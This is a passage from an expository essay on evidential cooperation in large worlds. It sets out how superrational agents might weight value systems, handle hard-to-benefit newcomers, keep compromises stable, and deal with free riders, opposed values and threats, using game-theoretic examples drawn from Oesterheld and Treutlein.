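4. Take the square root to get the standard deviation, which is about 0.1 for the rare goal and 0.5 for the common one.
5. Divide each utility function by its standard deviation. Achieving the rare goal now counts for about 10, and achieving the common goal counts for 2.

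After this adjustment, an agent should prefer a one-in-four chance of achieving the rare goal to a guarantee of achieving the common one. If only one outcome in 10,000 achieved the rare goal, that goal would count fifty times as much as the common one.

CLR favours this kind of correction because cooperators who sought only the most total value would concentrate on value systems that are easy to benefit and neglect the others, even when an unusual opportunity to help them came up. Oesterheld suggests an informal rule for the same purpose. Cooperators would give the hard-to-benefit value systems disproportionate attention whenever an opportunity arises, since the holders of those values would otherwise have little incentive to take part.

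Oesterheld also cites a more formal argument for variance normalization. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives all parties the same voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option wins. The method is hard to apply to ECL because nobody has a list of the outcomes that agents across the universe could bring about, let alone their probabilities.

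### What a hard-to-benefit newcomer costs

Oesterheld suggests a more direct standard of neutrality, choosing weights so that every member expects the same gain from the compromise. This again requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether the existing members want a newcomer.

Suppose two value systems have formed a compromise. Each has one region with one unit of resources and square-root returns, so each gets 1.41 instead of the 1 it would get alone. A third value system also has a region, but the same effort produces only a tenth as much for its goals, measured in a common unit such as happy lives. The figures below use this made-up case.

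| Rule | Each existing member | Newcomer | Newcomer's share of all effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 1.41 | 0.10 | – |
| Equal weights in the common unit | 2.12 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Variance normalization | 1.73 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Equal gains in the common unit | 1.15 | 0.25 | 70% |

With equal weights in the common unit, everyone works where effort produces the most. The existing members take over nearly all of the newcomer's region, so the newcomer would have been better off alone. If the newcomer is assumed to be as likely as anyone to receive a given amount of effort, variance normalization multiplies its utility by ten, and each value system gains 73%.

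Giving every member equal gains in the common unit requires spending far more effort on the newcomer's goals, because each unit of effort advances them so little. The existing members still do better than they would alone, but worse than they did as a pair. Oesterheld says that a badly chosen unit does less harm under an equal-gains rule than in an unweighted sum, because it changes only how much each member gains, not whether she gains. That is true compared with having no compromise, but the existing members could also keep the group small.

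CLR avoids this result by equalizing gains in variance-normalized units, which here gives the same equal division as variance normalization alone. Oesterheld also considers making each value system's gains proportional to the resources it invests. Otherwise, someone whose values are very common may have little reason to join, since she already benefits from whatever members who share her values receive.

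### Why normalization can leave a member worse off

Treutlein accepts that variance normalization equalizes voting power, but he objects that a member with equal power can still lose from the compromise. His example is the game in which player 1 can stop harming player 2. The squared distances from each player's average utility add up to 10 across the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization gives the players equal weights. This leaves player 1 worse off than she would be without a compromise.

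The same thing happens to the millionaire. If every way of dividing the resources is as likely as its mirror image, her utility varies exactly as much as the beggar's. Variance normalization then gives them equal weights and reduces her payoff from 10 to 7.78. The method corrects for goals that are hard to advance, but not for unequal contributions.

Treutlein suspects that every method that doesn't directly choose an efficient outcome may run into this problem. He prefers to choose the outcome with a bargaining solution and work out the corresponding weights afterwards. A bargaining solution can require that nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, which a formula for weights cannot guarantee. For the hard-to-benefit newcomer, the Nash solution gives the same result as variance normalization, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility and the three value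 systems are otherwise in the same position.

Oesterheld points out that when the three cake players already know who owns which cakes, no choice of weights reliably benefits all of them. Maximizing a weighted sum means giving all of each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it. With two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing unless two players tie exactly, and then the sum does not determine how to divide the cake between them.

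### Dividing a fixed supply among more people

*Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population* (Thomson, 2009) surveys economists' research on a simpler problem, how to divide a fixed bundle of goods among a group whose size can change. One requirement in this research, population monotonicity, is that no existing member may end up better off if new claimants arrive and the resources stay the same.

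*Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989), a chapter in a book by Thomson and Lensberg, explains this requirement as a form of solidarity. The newcomer's claim is as legitimate as anyone else's, and meeting it usually means that some existing members must give something up. When they do, the requirement prevents the other existing members from gaining.

The Nash solution can violate it. Suppose a group has a ton of iron and a ton of wood. Ann's project uses only iron, while Ben's uses iron and wood in equal amounts. Each gets 1 unit of utility for every ton of iron used, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. They compete only for iron, so the Nash solution gives each half of it, and half a ton of wood is left over.

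Now Cara joins with a project that uses only wood. The Nash solution reduces Ben's utility from 0.5 to 0.33, raises Ann's from 0.5 to 0.67, and gives Cara 0.67. Only Ben loses from her joining, because his project now competes with two others and each bit he gives up benefits both Ann and Cara.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash's, gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained. Before Cara arrives, Ann and Ben could each get at most 1, and each gets 0.5. After she arrives, each of the three could get at most 1. Ann and Ben still get 0.5 each, and Cara gets 0.5 from the leftover wood.

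*The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* proves that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution combines population monotonicity with four other conditions. These require that a solution waste nothing, not depend on the units of utility, not depend on who is who, and change only gradually when the problem does. The Nash solution meets these four conditions, so it must sometimes violate population monotonicity on the general class of problems that the theorem covers.

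The egalitarian solution also satisfies population monotonicity. Lahiri (1999), in *Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution*, defines it as an allocation that gives everyone equal utility, where no other allocation would make everyone better off. Existing members all have the same payoff, so their payoffs must change by the same amount, and they cannot all increase if the members have no more resources than before. But this solution depends on the units of utility, as Oesterheld's equal-gains rule does when it uses a common unit.

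Treutlein still considers the Nash solution more suitable for ECL, partly because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution ignores how many people hold a value system. In his example, three players start with 1 unit each, and players 1 and 2 have the same goals. The three players have one more unit to divide between the two sets of goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of it to each set, as if players 1 and 2 were one person. The Nash solution gives two thirds of it to the goals that players 1 and 2 share.

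Treutlein also finds the Nash solution better supported. One argument for it, from the economist Terje Lensberg, uses another condition on groups of different sizes. If some members' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate over what remains, those renegotiating should arrive at the payoffs they already had. Treutlein finds this very appealing. He adds that his literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution, though he admits this may be because it was published first.

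### When newcomers bring resources

Thomson studies fixed resources, where newcomers bring no resources of their own, as a special case that reveals differences between solutions. In ECL, the holders of a new value system usually control regions of their own, so the fixed-supply case is the worst case for existing members.

In the model with two existing members, suppose the newcomer's goals are as easy to benefit as theirs. If the newcomer has no region, adding it lowers each existing member's payoff from 1.41 to 1.15 with equal shares, but only to 1.33 under the Nash solution, which takes into account that the existing members could do without the newcomer. If the newcomer has a region of its own, each existing member's payoff rises to 1.73 under both rules.

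However, the existing members may not gain even if the newcomer brings resources. When the newcomer is hard to benefit and members equalize gains in the common unit, each existing member gets 1.12 if the newcomer has no region and 1.15 if it has one. Almost everything the newcomer contributes goes toward its own goals.

Economists also study games in which a larger group can achieve more. In these games, population monotonicity means that no player becomes worse off when others enter, which is the same test that existing members of a compromise would apply. Dogan's *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* identifies the games in which this is compatible with an egalitarian way of choosing an outcome from the core. They include all convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it. But these results assume that players can transfer payoffs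 to one another like money, which agents in ECL cannot do.

A division of gains is in the core if no subgroup would do better by leaving, but it can still make some existing members worse off when new ones join. *Population Monotonicity in Newsvendor Games* considers businesses that pool their stock and share the cost. Even when the cost shares are in the core, they can rise for some existing members as the group grows.

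### Agreeing before knowing who is easy to benefit

All these attempts to protect value systems that are hard to benefit assume that members know, or can estimate, which ones those are. Agents who did not know whether their own values were hard to benefit might prefer weights that favour whoever is easiest to benefit.

CLR's post illustrates the idea with a pizza that Gloor shares with his brother. Normally, the fair division is half each. But suppose Gloor likes pizza much more and is much hungrier. Either brother could have been the hungrier one, so if they had agreed on a rule before finding out, both would have expected to do better by giving that person more. An updateless agent keeps to the agreement that would have been rational to make beforehand, even after learning that she loses by it.

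Oesterheld describes a version with a cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. They know that a machine will make only one flavour, but not which. Each will be able to send either some cake to himself or 20% more to the other agent.

Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and an agent who sends cake to himself gets one cake, worth 2 to him in his favourite flavour and 1 in the other. If both agents keep their cake, each expects a value of 1.5. If each always sends his cake to the other, each expects 1.8. If they agree to send everything to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes, that agent gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4 to him and the other gets nothing. Each then expects a value of 2.2.

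The next day they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under the agreement, agent 1 now gets nothing, although he could have had 1 without a compromise. Oesterheld says that variance normalization at this point would double the weight of agent 1's utility and lead each agent to send his cake to the other. Both agents would have rejected this change the day before, so Oesterheld concludes that they should commit in advance.

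The same reasoning applies to the hard-to-benefit newcomer. Suppose an agent thinks her value system is equally likely to be any of the three, and her utility is on the same scale in each case. Her expected payoff is 1.42 with equal weights in the common unit, 1.21 with variance normalization, and 0.85 with equal gains in the common unit. She would choose equal weights, even though they give the hard-to-benefit value system only 0.02.

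Gloor finds the arguments for updatelessness intriguing but is sceptical about using it in ECL. He doubts that people could keep an updateless commitment after learning they had lost. He also sees no clear point at which someone is ignorant enough to make one, because even a person who has thought little about other value systems probably has a rough idea of whether hers is easy to benefit. If she commits because she expects to win, she has no reason to think agents who expect to lose will commit too.

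In the three-member example, a rough suspicion that her value system was the hard one to benefit would not change her preference. She would prefer equal weights to variance normalization unless she was more than 72% sure of this, and she would prefer them to no compromise unless she was more than 93% sure. But Gloor's objection is about whether her decision is good evidence of what others will decide. An agent who is 20% sure of losing and one who is 80% sure are in different positions, so the first agent's commitment may be poor evidence about the second's.

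Oesterheld doubts that agents will often be sure that a set of weights is bad for their values overall. They would need reliable knowledge about the opportunities that cooperators have throughout the universe, and they learn little about that from losing in their own region.

Treutlein points out that even updateless agents must start from some beliefs, and will refuse a compromise that looks bad given those beliefs. Gloor allows only a weaker commitment, in which people could agree now to act as if they had made a commitment earlier if, after thinking more about updatelessness, they conclude that making one would have been rational.

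## When a smaller group does better on its own

An agent who dislikes a compromise can keep cooperating with some of the members and ignore the rest, rather than go back to serving only her own goals. The Nash solution never leaves anyone worse off than at the disagreement point, but two or three members might still do better as a group of their own.

Nobody can stop the members of an ECL compromise from forming such a group, because they have signed no agreement, no authority supervises them, and the members they drop will never find out. Treutlein therefore wants a compromise to be stable, meaning that no subgroup can do better by leaving. Otherwise, he warns, agents must also work out which groups will form.

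### The core

The core is the set of outcomes that are stable in this sense. The group that could do better can be any size, from a single player to all the players, as long as every member would gain.

Some games have no stable outcome. In an example from *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015), a player alone gets 0, any two players can secure 0.75 together, and all three can secure 1. If all three split the 1 equally, any two of them have about 0.67 between them and could leave to get 0.75. Every other division also gives some pair a reason to leave. For all three pairs to stay, each pair must get at least 0.75, which adds up to 2.25. That sum counts each player twice, so the three payoffs would have to total at least 1.125, which is more than the 1 available.

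A pair that leaves this game can ignore what the third player does next. In ECL, outsiders can still affect the goals of a group that has left, so whether leaving benefits the group may depend on how they respond. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), a computer science paper, starts with a cautious definition, under which a group leaves only if it gains whatever the outsiders do. It then adds a stricter version of the core and describes the literature on this difficulty as very large.

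### A member who is easy to help and gives little

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can fall outside the core even when the core is not empty. In his example, each of three players chooses whose goals to serve. The numbers in brackets are what a player's choice adds to the utilities of players 1, 2 and 3.

| | Serve own goals | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
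| Player 2 | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | – |

If everyone works alone, each player gets 3. If players 1 and 2 serve each other as well as themselves, both get at least 5, whatever player 3 does. Player 3 still gets 3 from her own efforts.

The players can also divide their effort between options. Under the Nash solution, players 1 and 2 each spend two thirds of their effort on serving everyone and one third on serving just the two of them, while player 3 serves only herself. The payoffs are 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. All three do better than they would alone, and player 3 gains twice as much as either of the others. But players 1 and 2 each get 0.67 less than they could have had as a pair. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is similarly unstable because it also gives the largest gain to player 3, who contributes least.

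Treutlein notes that the payoffs (5, 5, 3) are stable. They give player 3 no more than she would get without cooperation, and his table implies that no stable outcome gives her more. To raise her payoff by 3, players 1 and 2 would have to give up 0.75 each. If she spent all her effort on helping them in return, she would lose the 3 she gained, and they would get back only 0.5 each.

Including player 3 could benefit everyone if she could produce 1 for each of the others instead of 0.5. If she then worked entirely for them, and they spent 80% of their effort on serving everyone, the payoffs would be 5.2, 5.2 and 3.2, which is better for all three than leaving her out. However, the Nash solution would instead give players 1 and 2 about 4.56 each and player 3 about 5.33, so the pair would still do better alone. A smaller group can therefore do better without a newcomer who could benefit everyone,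 because the rule for sharing gains gives her too much.

### When two players' deal harms a third

In the first example, player 3 only misses out on a possible gain when she is excluded. Treutlein's second example shows that exclusion can leave her worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

| | Serve own goals | Serve a goal that players 1 and 2 share | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
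| Player 2 | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 3 | (0, 0, 5) | – | – |

Suppose player 1 wants forests and player 2 wants coral reefs, and both also love music. Player 3 cares about wildlife of every kind, so when players 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals, player 3 benefits from both the forests and the reefs. Without cooperation, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15.

If players 1 and 2 choose the option that serves everyone, the payoffs rise to 6, 6 and 17, which is also the Nash solution. But if they both turn to music, they get 8 each and player 3 falls to 5. They have only stopped doing things that happened to benefit her, without threatening her or trying to hurt her. She can't make them reconsider, because nothing she does affects their goals.

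No stable outcome in this game gives every player at least what she would have had without cooperation. Player 3 would have had 15, but any outcome that gives her at least that much is unstable because players 1 and 2 could do better by turning to music. The payoffs (8, 8, 5) are stable. A few unequal deals between players 1 and 2 are also stable, but they give player 3 at most 8.75.

A narrow compromise can therefore be worse overall than no compromise. The three payoffs total 25 without cooperation, 29 when all three players cooperate, and 21 when players 1 and 2 cooperate alone. These totals depend on the units of utility, but player 3 loses when the other two cooperate alone, whatever the units.

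### Does a stable compromise always exist?

Whether the second example has any stable outcome depends on what player 3 can count on if she refuses a deal. If the others would go back to their separate goals, she can count on 15, and the core is empty. If they would form a pair, she can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is in the core. Treutlein considers three assumptions about how outsiders respond to a group that leaves:

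| Outsiders are assumed to | Player 3 can count on | Does a stable outcome always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| do their worst, even at their own expense | 5 | yes |
| form groups and choose deals that are efficient for those groups | 5 | yes |
| serve only their own goals | 15 | no |

Both positive answers assume additive separability. Treutlein prefers the assumption in the middle row because it involves no threats. Outsiders may make whatever deals suit them, and a group considering leaving must expect the efficient deal that is worst for it, but nobody acts just to punish the group. He proves that the core is never empty under this assumption.

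His proof uses a theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf, but a three-player game is enough to show why additive separability helps. Suppose each of the three possible pairs could beat some proposed compromise. Each player could then spend half her effort on what she would do with one partner and half on what she would do with the other. Because contributions add up, this plan gives every player at least the average of what she would get in her two pairs. She prefers both pairs to the proposal, so she also prefers this plan. The three players together can therefore beat the proposal without splitting up. In the game with 0.75 for each pair, the same averaging would require a total of 1.125, which the three players cannot produce.

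The theorem shows that a stable outcome exists, but not which one to choose. In the first example, (5, 5, 3) is stable, and so are outcomes that favour player 1 or player 2 heavily, such as (5.4, 3, 3). Agents who cannot communicate would still have to settle on the same one. The proof also assumes that everyone knows the other players' goals and options. Treutlein leaves open what happens if some value systems are not additively separable.

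Because the core is empty in the second example, he doubts that the outcome without cooperation is the right disagreement point. He suggests instead that each player's disagreement payoff be the most she can produce for herself, plus the least that others might do for her if they formed their own groups and made efficient deals. He presents this as a way to reach a stable bargaining solution.

His theorem implies that some stable outcome gives everyone at least this new disagreement payoff. But the Nash solution need not select that outcome, and in his two examples it doesn't. In the first, the disagreement point is still (3, 3, 3), so the Nash solution is still (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). In the second, the new point is (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution becomes (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 would still prefer to leave and get 8 each.

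Treutlein also observes that the Nash solution is always stable if the disagreement point lies in the core. With (5, 5, 3) as the disagreement point in the first example, the Nash solution would also be (5, 5, 3). But this doesn't remove the difficulty, because agents would have to agree on a stable outcome before they started to bargain.

### Does the argument for helping without repayment protect player 3?

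Player 3 might appeal to the argument that cooperators should help even those who cannot repay them, because other agents may then be helping them in the same way. But her own decisions do not support this appeal, because under the Nash solution she serves only herself, as she would have done anyway. Player 1 would therefore gain nothing even if player 3's decisions perfectly matched player 1's.

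Player 1's reason to include player 3 has to come from agents elsewhere who could help player 1's values while giving up little, but who would get little in return. Those agents face the same choice about someone like player 1 that player 1 faces about player 3. The argument therefore works only if agents with player 1's values are sometimes in player 3's position and player 1's decision is evidence about what the better-placed agents will do.

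Suppose, for illustration, that many groups of three play each of Treutlein's games, and that each value system is in player 3's place one time in three. If all agents follow the same policy, and utilities are on the same scale in every place, a value system's average payoffs are:

| Policy | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | 3 | 8.33 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 4.33 | 7 |
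| All three cooperate under the Nash solution | 4.78 | 9.67 |

Including player 3 is the best policy in both games. In the second, every value system does worse in a universe where every pair leaves than in one where nobody cooperates.

These averages depend on how often a value system is in the weak position. In the first example, including player 3 benefits a value system only if it is in her position more than 20% of the time, and in the second, more than about 14%. An agent whose values are almost never in that position does better if everyone excludes player 3.

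The averages also depend on all agents deciding alike. Suppose instead that only agents with the same values are sure to decide alike. Over three games of the first type, an agent's values are in a strong position twice. If she and those who share her values include player 3, those values lose 0.67 in total. If everyone else includes player 3 too, her values lose another 0.67 because their partners include player 3, but gain 2.67 in the remaining game, a further net gain of 2. So including player 3 is worthwhile if the agent's decision raises the probability that others will do the same by more than a third. In the second example, it has to raise the probability by more than a fifth.

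Whether value systems really end up in each other's positions depends on why player 3 has so little to offer. If she lives in a poor region, agents with player 1's values probably live in poor regions elsewhere and need the same generosity. But if her goals make her easy to help, they may be easy to serve everywhere. If so, agents with player 1's values would never be in her position, and no degree of correlation would give player 1 a reason to include her.

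The correlation player 3 most needs may also be the weakest. *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* argues that the link between two agents' decisions weakens as they differ in more important ways. An agent in a rich region who includes a poor neighbour has good evidence about other rich agents who think like her, but less about agents so much richer that her own region looks poor to them.

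### Should the strong cooperate with the weak?

A weak civilisation in a deal with a strong one is in much the same position as player 3. The strong one can help it using few resources but can expect little in return. According to LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade*, such trade works only if the two sides are close enough in power for the weaker to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

Oesterheld thinks superrational cooperation can extend further. He imagines a universe whose civilisations began at different times and mostly hide from each other, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. The leader of one civilisation finds a much more primitive one, whose people suffer from diseases that her technology could cure instantly. Her advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. Oesterheld argues that she has good reason to refuse if her decision correlates strongly enough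 with those of other leaders, because a stronger civilisation may one day face the same choice about hers.

A forum post, *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation in game theory*, makes a similar argument for any agent that might eventually meet a stronger one. Treating weaker agents well is a kind of insurance. An agent who does so follows the rule she wants stronger agents to follow. The post predicts that those who accept this rule will form a larger alliance than any other. The argument is informal and includes no model of how likely such meetings are or how much an agent gives up by treating weaker agents well.

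One commenter on the post objected that an agent who knew it was the strongest in the universe would not need the insurance. Weaker agents would know this, and any agent that believed itself the strongest would go without the insurance. This resembles the donation ladder with known positions, where the first player's defection removes the second player's reason to cooperate. The post's author replied that no agent could be sure of its rank without explaining why nobody has observed other civilisations. Oesterheld likewise thinks that civilisations help to preserve cooperation by hiding. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would learn that it had nothing to fear. It would then lose its reason to be friendly, unless it was updateless or had already committed itself.

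Another objection in the same discussion concerns two civilisations with nearly the same starting point, one of which makes sacrifices to accommodate weaker allies while the other seizes whatever it can. The commenter found it unclear which would win if they met. If the ruthless one usually expands faster, most of the universe's resources may end up with agents who never adopted the rule.

The post's author answered that the weak need very little, so a strong civilisation could set aside a small protected area for them and devote everything else to growth and defence. This answer is more convincing if protection takes a fixed amount of resources than if it slows growth. A civilisation that gives up 1% of its resources once will stay about 1% smaller than an otherwise identical rival. But if helping the weak reduces its growth from 2% to 1.9% per period, it will have only about 37% of its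 rival's resources after a thousand periods.

The objection is weaker in ECL, because civilisations in disconnected regions never compete with each other. Ruthless agents can still crowd out cooperators within a region, which leaves fewer resources with those who might take part. In Treutlein's model, a loss that affects all value systems equally reduces everyone's gains without changing their relative weights, so it gives no reason to drop player 3 in particular. Competition would matter more for her if cooperators who deal only with strong partners outgrew those who also help the weak, because most of the remaining cooperators would then exclude her.

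### Can a subgroup leave on its own?

The core applies to players who can choose independently of those they leave behind. Superrational agents may not be able to do that, since deciding to form a smaller group is evidence that similar reasoners are trying to form smaller groups too.

In the game where any two players can secure 0.75, this makes leaving much less attractive. Because the three players are in identical positions, if one reasons that she should leave with a partner, the other two are likely to reason the same way, and they have no way to settle who pairs with whom. If each picks a partner at random, a given player's choice has only a 50% chance of being mutual, so she can expect 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.19, compared with 0.33 if all three stay together and share equally. Even if a rule guaranteed that exactly one pair would form, a player who did not yet know whether she would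 be in it could expect only 0.25. So although this game has no stable outcome in the usual sense, players whose decisions match would do best to stay together.

Treutlein's first example lacks this symmetry. Players 1 and 2 can easily see that they should choose each other, and player 3 has nobody to leave with. If she imitates them by looking after her own interests, she takes the same action as under the Nash solution, so players 1 and 2 lose nothing by her response.

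Correlation even helps the pair stay together. If player 1 served only herself while player 2 kept to the pair's deal, player 1 would get 5.5 instead of 5. But player 2 is in the same position and would probably do the same, leaving both with 3. So superrationality gives each of them a reason not to cheat the other, but their reason not to drop player 3 depends on distant agents who might drop them.

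Whether those distant agents will do so depends on how similar the decisions are. If an agent describes her choice as "leave whenever a subgroup does better", she has reason to fear that others will apply the same rule to her. If she describes it as "cooperate with partners who can reciprocate", she might expect the rule never to exclude her. Gloor's warning about superrationalizing applies to both descriptions. If she chose a rule because she was confident of being among the stronger members, her choice is weak evidence of what agents without that confidence will do.

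Equilibrium theory does not settle the matter either. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's action is best for her given what it indicates about the others' actions. He proves that any outcome can be such an equilibrium if it is at least as good for everyone as the outcome without cooperation. In the first example, this includes both the Nash solution with player 3 and the pair's deal that leaves her with a payoff of 3. A player will keep to the whole compromise if she expects it to collapse when she departs from it, but will leave if she expects her partner to leave with her.

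Treutlein lists as an open question whether an agent can rigorously justify such expectations, for example by inferring that others will probably choose the Nash solution if she does. An agent who wants to leave the wider compromise needs an inference at least as demanding, because she has to expect her intended partners to leave too, to draw the new group's boundary where she does, and to include her.

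## Threats, free riders and opposed values

A group may have better reasons to stay small than keeping more of the gains. Some newcomers might take its help and give nothing back, some might want the opposite of what a member wants, and some might gain by threatening other members. Oesterheld writes about free riders and opposed values, and Treutlein writes about threats. Neither works out how these dangers change as a compromise grows, so what this section says about that is inference.

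### Free riders

Oesterheld accepts that cooperators will help many agents who never cooperate. The cooperators get nothing in return, but the existence of these free riders doesn't weaken the evidence an agent has about everyone else.

The burden free riders impose depends on whether any cooperators share their values. In ECL, an agent promotes a value system and can't reserve her help for particular people who hold it. If a thousand agents want the universe to contain great music and only ten of them cooperate, the other 990 benefit without any extra effort from her.

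A value system that no cooperator holds takes effort away from the others. In the equal-share model with square-root returns, ten value systems whose holders cooperate get 3.16 each. If the cooperators also serve ten value systems whose holders all free ride, the original ten get 2.24 each. If they serve ninety such systems, the original ten get 1 each, the same as they would get alone. With linear returns, adding even one such system leaves the original ten worse off than if their holders had worked alone.

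On Earth, free riders might also pretend to be cooperators. CLR's preliminary weights depend partly on how many adherents of a value system are seriously interested in ECL, which gives people a reason to feign interest. Suppose two value systems have ten interested adherents each, and ten more people feign interest on behalf of one of them. That system's weight doubles, and with square-root returns its share of everyone's effort rises from 50% to 80%. CLR's next step is to flatten the weights using surveys that may include people who reject superrationality, which would remove some of this advantage.

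Oesterheld argues that someone who accepts ECL has no such reason to pretend. In ordinary cooperation, people respond to what they see, so a convincing pretence can work as well as real help, and help that nobody notices is not reciprocated. He suggests that this is why governments publicize international agreements that achieve little. In ECL, agents do not observe each other, and an agent who talks about cooperation without trying to benefit other value systems has evidence that similar reasoners do the same.

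As before, with two value systems and square-root returns, sharing equally is better than cheating only if the other side's decisions have at least a 41% chance of matching hers.

Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to guarding against cheats. An agent who spends her time working out how others might deceive her should expect similar reasoners to waste their time that way too. His argument does not apply to someone who rejects ECL but pretends to accept it, because that person's choice is poor evidence about what sincere cooperators do.

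### Agents who do the opposite

Cooperating could do harm if it made other agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld considers this unlikely. Suppose someone believes that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have thought about ECL cooperate, and then learns that one randomly chosen agent does. They would naturally raise their estimate slightly, whereas a negative correlation would require them to lower it. A few agents may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

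Oesterheld argues against trying to exploit others by becoming an agent who always does the opposite of what they do, and so defects when they cooperate. Such an agent would first have to find out what the others do, and would then have to cooperate whenever they defect. If her decisions didn't already correlate with theirs, she could simply defect without changing herself. If they did, her attempt to change herself would be evidence that the others were attempting it too.

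Negative correlation between agents' decisions also has a mathematical limit. If Ann always does the opposite of Ben, and Ben always does the opposite of Cara, then Ann and Cara always agree. Oesterheld counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and uses covariance to measure how far two agents' decisions vary together. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, an average agent's cooperation, compared with its defection, is associated with at most one fewer expected cooperator among the others, and possibly with *n* − 1 more.

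This limit applies to all agents together, so trade between value systems can still fail. Suppose half the agents hold one value system and half another, and each agent does the same as those who share her values and the opposite of the rest. In this case, an agent who cooperates can expect every possible trading partner to defect. The limit permits this because the agents who share her values almost exactly balance those who don't.

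On average, a wide compromise is less exposed to negative correlation between value systems than a narrow one. If all holders of a value system make the same decision, and each value system's holders are equally likely to cooperate, the average correlation between pairs of *k* value systems cannot be lower than −1/(*k* − 1). This minimum is −1 for two value systems, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for a hundred.

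### Opposed values

Some agents are willing to cooperate but have nothing to exchange, like the queen and king with their steel in Oesterheld's example. Economists call this situation zero-sum.

People who disagree sharply about one issue may still both gain by turning to a concern they share, as Ord suggested for charities on opposite sides of gun control. CLR therefore advises cooperators to give low priority to projects in which value systems harm each other. It also suggests that people whose priorities clash with those of others may think about cooperation more often and discover ECL early. If so, an unusually large share of the value systems among early participants might have opponents.

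A value system whose goals are the exact reverse of a member's is more dangerous. Suppose one group of agents wants statues, another wants music, and a third wants as few statues as possible. Each group has one region with one unit of resources and square-root returns. The third group can do nothing useful in its own region because there are no statues there.

| | Statue lovers | Music lovers | Statue opponents |
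|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Compromise without the opponents | 1.41 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Compromise of all three, equal weights | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Compromise of all three, nobody worse off than with no compromise | 1 | up to 2.83 | −1 |

With equal weights, a statue's value to the statue lovers cancels its disvalue to the opponents, so everyone makes music. The statue lovers get nothing, although they could have had 1 on their own. If the compromise must leave nobody worse off than before, the statue lovers can have no fewer statues than they would make alone, and the opponents will accept no more. The statue lovers therefore lose everything they would have gained from the compromise, while the music lovers benefit from the opponents' idle region.

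A member who doesn't know which value systems will join is therefore more likely to face an opponent in a larger group. If each other member has a 1% chance of being her exact opposite, and these chances are independent, she has a 63% chance of facing at least one opponent in a compromise with 99 others. Complete opposition may be much rarer than 1%. The ecologists and animal welfarists in Tomasik's example disagree about wild nature, but each side can still get most of what it wants.

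Agents may also be tempted to dismiss a conflict of values by deciding that the other side would agree with them if it thought more clearly. Oesterheld thinks it is sometimes right to look past what people say they want. If a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it contains poison, most people would say she shouldn't get it. But he notices that he is tempted to believe deep ecologists would support intervening in nature if they understood evolution and wild animal suffering. An environmentalist might equally believe that Oesterheld would want to preserve nature if he spent more time contemplating its beauty.

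Oesterheld regards correcting others' values in one's own favour as a form of superrationalizing, since an agent who does this should expect others to do the same to her values. In principle, he would let each agent's preferences determine how others may idealize her values, though he admits that finding out what distant agents would approve seems very difficult.

### How a threat changes the bargain

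Even agents with nothing to trade can have something to bargain about if one can hurt the other. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Whether the Nash bargaining solution rewards Alice depends on the disagreement point. If both would keep their money without a deal, there is nothing to gain and nobody pays. If Alice would press the button, she would have $9,500 and Bob nothing. A deal then saves $10,500, which the Nash solution divides equally. Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250, so on this view she could have demanded $4,750.

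The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1953 that players might choose their disagreement actions, the actions they would take if there were no deal, with the effect on the deal in mind. The Nash solution then determines the deal from the resulting payoffs. At the threat point, no player could get a better deal by choosing a different disagreement action.

Treutlein shows that this can leave someone worse off than if nobody had tried to compromise. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2 in his example, with labels added for the actions. He assigns the three columns to player 1, but his results hold only if player 2 chooses among them.

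| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 serves own goals | Player 2 punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 serves own goals | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

1. Without a deal or a threat, both players serve their own goals and get 3. The Nash solution measured from (3, 3) is mutual cooperation, with 4 for each.
2. Player 2 instead commits to punishing if there is no deal. Player 1's best reply is to serve own goals, so the threat point is (−3, 2). Carrying out the threat would reduce player 2's payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6.
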